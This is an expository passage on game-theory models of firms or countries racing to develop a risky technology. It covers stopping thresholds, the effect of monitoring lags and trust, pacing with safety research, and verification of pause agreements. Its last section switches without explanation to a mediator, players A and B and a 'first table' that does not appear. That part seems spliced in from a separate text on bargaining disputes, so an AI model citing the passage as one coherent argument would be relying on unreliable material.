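Two identical firms develop their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep profiting from what they have built.

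Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% if its rival stands still. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by 40% a year, so it reaches 50% after 2.3 years. If both firms see each other's decisions instantly, neither goes beyond that point:

1. If one firm stops then, the other faces a risk at least as large as its gain from continuing, so it also stops.
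2. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping.
3. A firm that carried on would be taking too large a risk even if its rival stood still, and its rival would in fact be advancing too.

Neither firm stops earlier in this example, because its rival would still want to continue and would take the lead. With other profit functions, both firms may stop before the threshold, but at different times.

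A delay in seeing that the rival has stopped changes this. The firm that stops second now gains a lead before it hears the news. Suppose the risk of disaster stays at a rate of 100% a year, equivalent to a 63% chance within a year. A rival's progress reduces profit at a rate of 25% a year, and the discount rate is 10%. If the news takes an average of one month, the payoffs, measured in years of current profit, are:

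| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops first, and this firm stops on hearing of it | 9.6 |
| This firm stops first, and the rival stops on hearing of it | 9.1 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 |

The prize for stopping second is about 0.5, but each firm loses about 0.6 in every month that both continue.

This differs slightly from the standard war of attrition because a tie is better than winning. If both firms trust each other to be rational, stopping together is an equilibrium. A fight can occur only if they fail to agree on a date and each waits for the other to move first.

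### How far the race overshoots

When news travels slowly enough, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time. In the example, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. With a shorter average lag, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

For lags shorter than about three weeks, Fudenberg and Koh also derive a limit on how far the leading firm goes beyond the threshold. The expected overshoot is at most five months of development when the lag averages a week, and at most 15 days when it averages a day. These limits cover all equilibria, so the overshoot may be much smaller. Faster news reduces the overshoot because the second firm has less time to build a lead, while the loss from continuing together stays the same.

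### How much trust early stopping needs

Now suppose each firm might be a stubborn type that never stops. *Trust* here means the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With an average lag of two years, the example has three zones:

- **Below about 9%**, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium.
- **Between 9% and 17%**, rational firms may stop together immediately, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.
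- **Above 17%**, immediate stopping is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms never stop is limited. If trust is 50%, that chance is at most 4.4%.

The boundaries are low because racing is so dangerous in this example that even a small chance that the rival will follow can make stopping worthwhile.

Faster news can make matters worse before it makes them better. The next table gives a firm's expected payoffs when trust is about 8%. The second and third columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date.

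| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, waiting for proof takes so long that a firm does better to stop on the agreed date. With a one-year lag, waiting is safer and the delay does less harm, so both firms would wait and the agreement would collapse. Neither will stop first, because its rival would still take too long to find out for that to be worthwhile. With a three-month lag, stopping first is better than racing forever, so one firm can lead and a rational rival will follow.

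For this level of trust, the agreement becomes impossible when the average lag falls below 2.3 years, and early stopping becomes possible again below about seven months. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race until disaster is still 56% with a three-month lag and 30% with instant news.

An inspection scheme that cuts the lag from three years to one could therefore do harm, while one that cuts it to three months could help. These lags depend on the chosen profits and risks, so a real inspector can't use them to decide how fast to work. But they show why a modest improvement in monitoring may not improve cooperation.

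### Unequal firms, temporary pauses and uncertain risks

Fudenberg and Koh note that when everyone sees every decision immediately, the argument for stopping at the threshold extends from two firms to larger groups. The argument could fail if the risk depended on how many firms were developing advanced systems, because each firm that stopped would make it safer for the others to continue.

Unequal competitors may disagree about whether to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a leading country and its rival both prefer to pause when they are nearly level and the danger is high enough. In other cases, the leader prefers to pause, but the country behind still gains by trying to catch up.

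In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers how much time a paused leader would have to respond if its rival secretly continued. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs a year to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. A delay in responding that is harmless when the follower has less computing power could therefore be too long when the two are equal.

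Stopping also need not be permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading technology is ahead of that research. The firms can race or limit their progress to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*.

Suppose profits respond to progress as before, the discount rate is 30%, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If getting ahead of safety research brings a disaster risk below 12.5% a year, lasting pacing is not an equilibrium. If the risk is between 12.5% and 25%, lasting pacing and unrestrained racing are both equilibria. Above 25%, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while.

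A lag makes pacing harder because a firm can secretly build a lead before its rival responds. With a risk of 15% a year, pacing fails if the lag exceeds about 14 months. With a risk of 20%, pacing still works with a lag of four and a half years. Shorter lags never hurt in this model, but the model has no stubborn types, whose possible presence made waiting for proof attractive in *Racing to Ruin*.

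The assumption that both firms know the risk may be the least realistic. In the earlier example, a firm that thought the initial risk was 10% instead of 20% would want to continue for 4 years rather than 2.3. It wouldn't stop at 2.3 years just because a more cautious rival did, unless it took the rival's decision as evidence that the risk was higher.

It also matters whether the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping only keeps the risk from growing further. If the risk grows by 40% a year and profits grow by 50%, a firm following Fudenberg and Koh's modified rule would never stop. A higher level of risk can even prolong the race, because a firm that will probably lose everything anyway has less to protect.

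### How each lever can misfire

Raising the wrong player's cost of delay can make a quick settlement less likely. Suppose A and B are again stubborn with probability 5% each, and a mediator doubles only A's cost. A and B are now equally strong, so the chance that B concedes at the start falls from 78% to zero. Doubling B's cost instead would raise that chance to 89%. A mediator who penalises the apparently stronger side may therefore prolong a dispute that would probably have ended at once.

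A one-off fine for starting a dispute may deter people from starting one, but once they have paid it, it gives neither side a reason to concede. A penalty that falls on the public also has little effect unless the public can put pressure on the negotiators. If both players are truly stubborn, doubling the weekly cost doubles their losses without making either concede sooner.

Compensation can encourage new disputes. In the first table, each player expects to gain nothing from the basic contest but 3 when the winner pays the conceder. If starting a dispute costs less than 3, more people will want to be in one. Offers that improve over time can also encourage delay. If waiting costs 1 a week but a mediator adds 1.5 to the conceder's compensation every week, both players gain by waiting.

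A player who offers the payment may also seem weak, just as a player does by softening a demand in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model. An offer from a mediator avoids this problem if neither side has to ask for it.

If one side is given the power to impose a settlement, the other can no longer hold out, but the stronger side may then shift most of the burden onto the weaker one, as happened in France in 1926. The prospect of such a change can also cause delay. Alesina and colleagues point out that before an election, both sides may wait to see who gains power. Negotiators also have little reason to settle before a deadline they expect to extend.

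Monitoring can stop working even if inspectors do their job equally well throughout. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a rival that cheats can catch up more quickly each month. This leaves countries less time to respond, and they must pay for closer monitoring. The agreement is worthwhile for both countries only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan's figures rest on assumed payoffs, but inspectors planning a five-year pause would need to know how fast a cheating rival could advance in the final year as well as the first.
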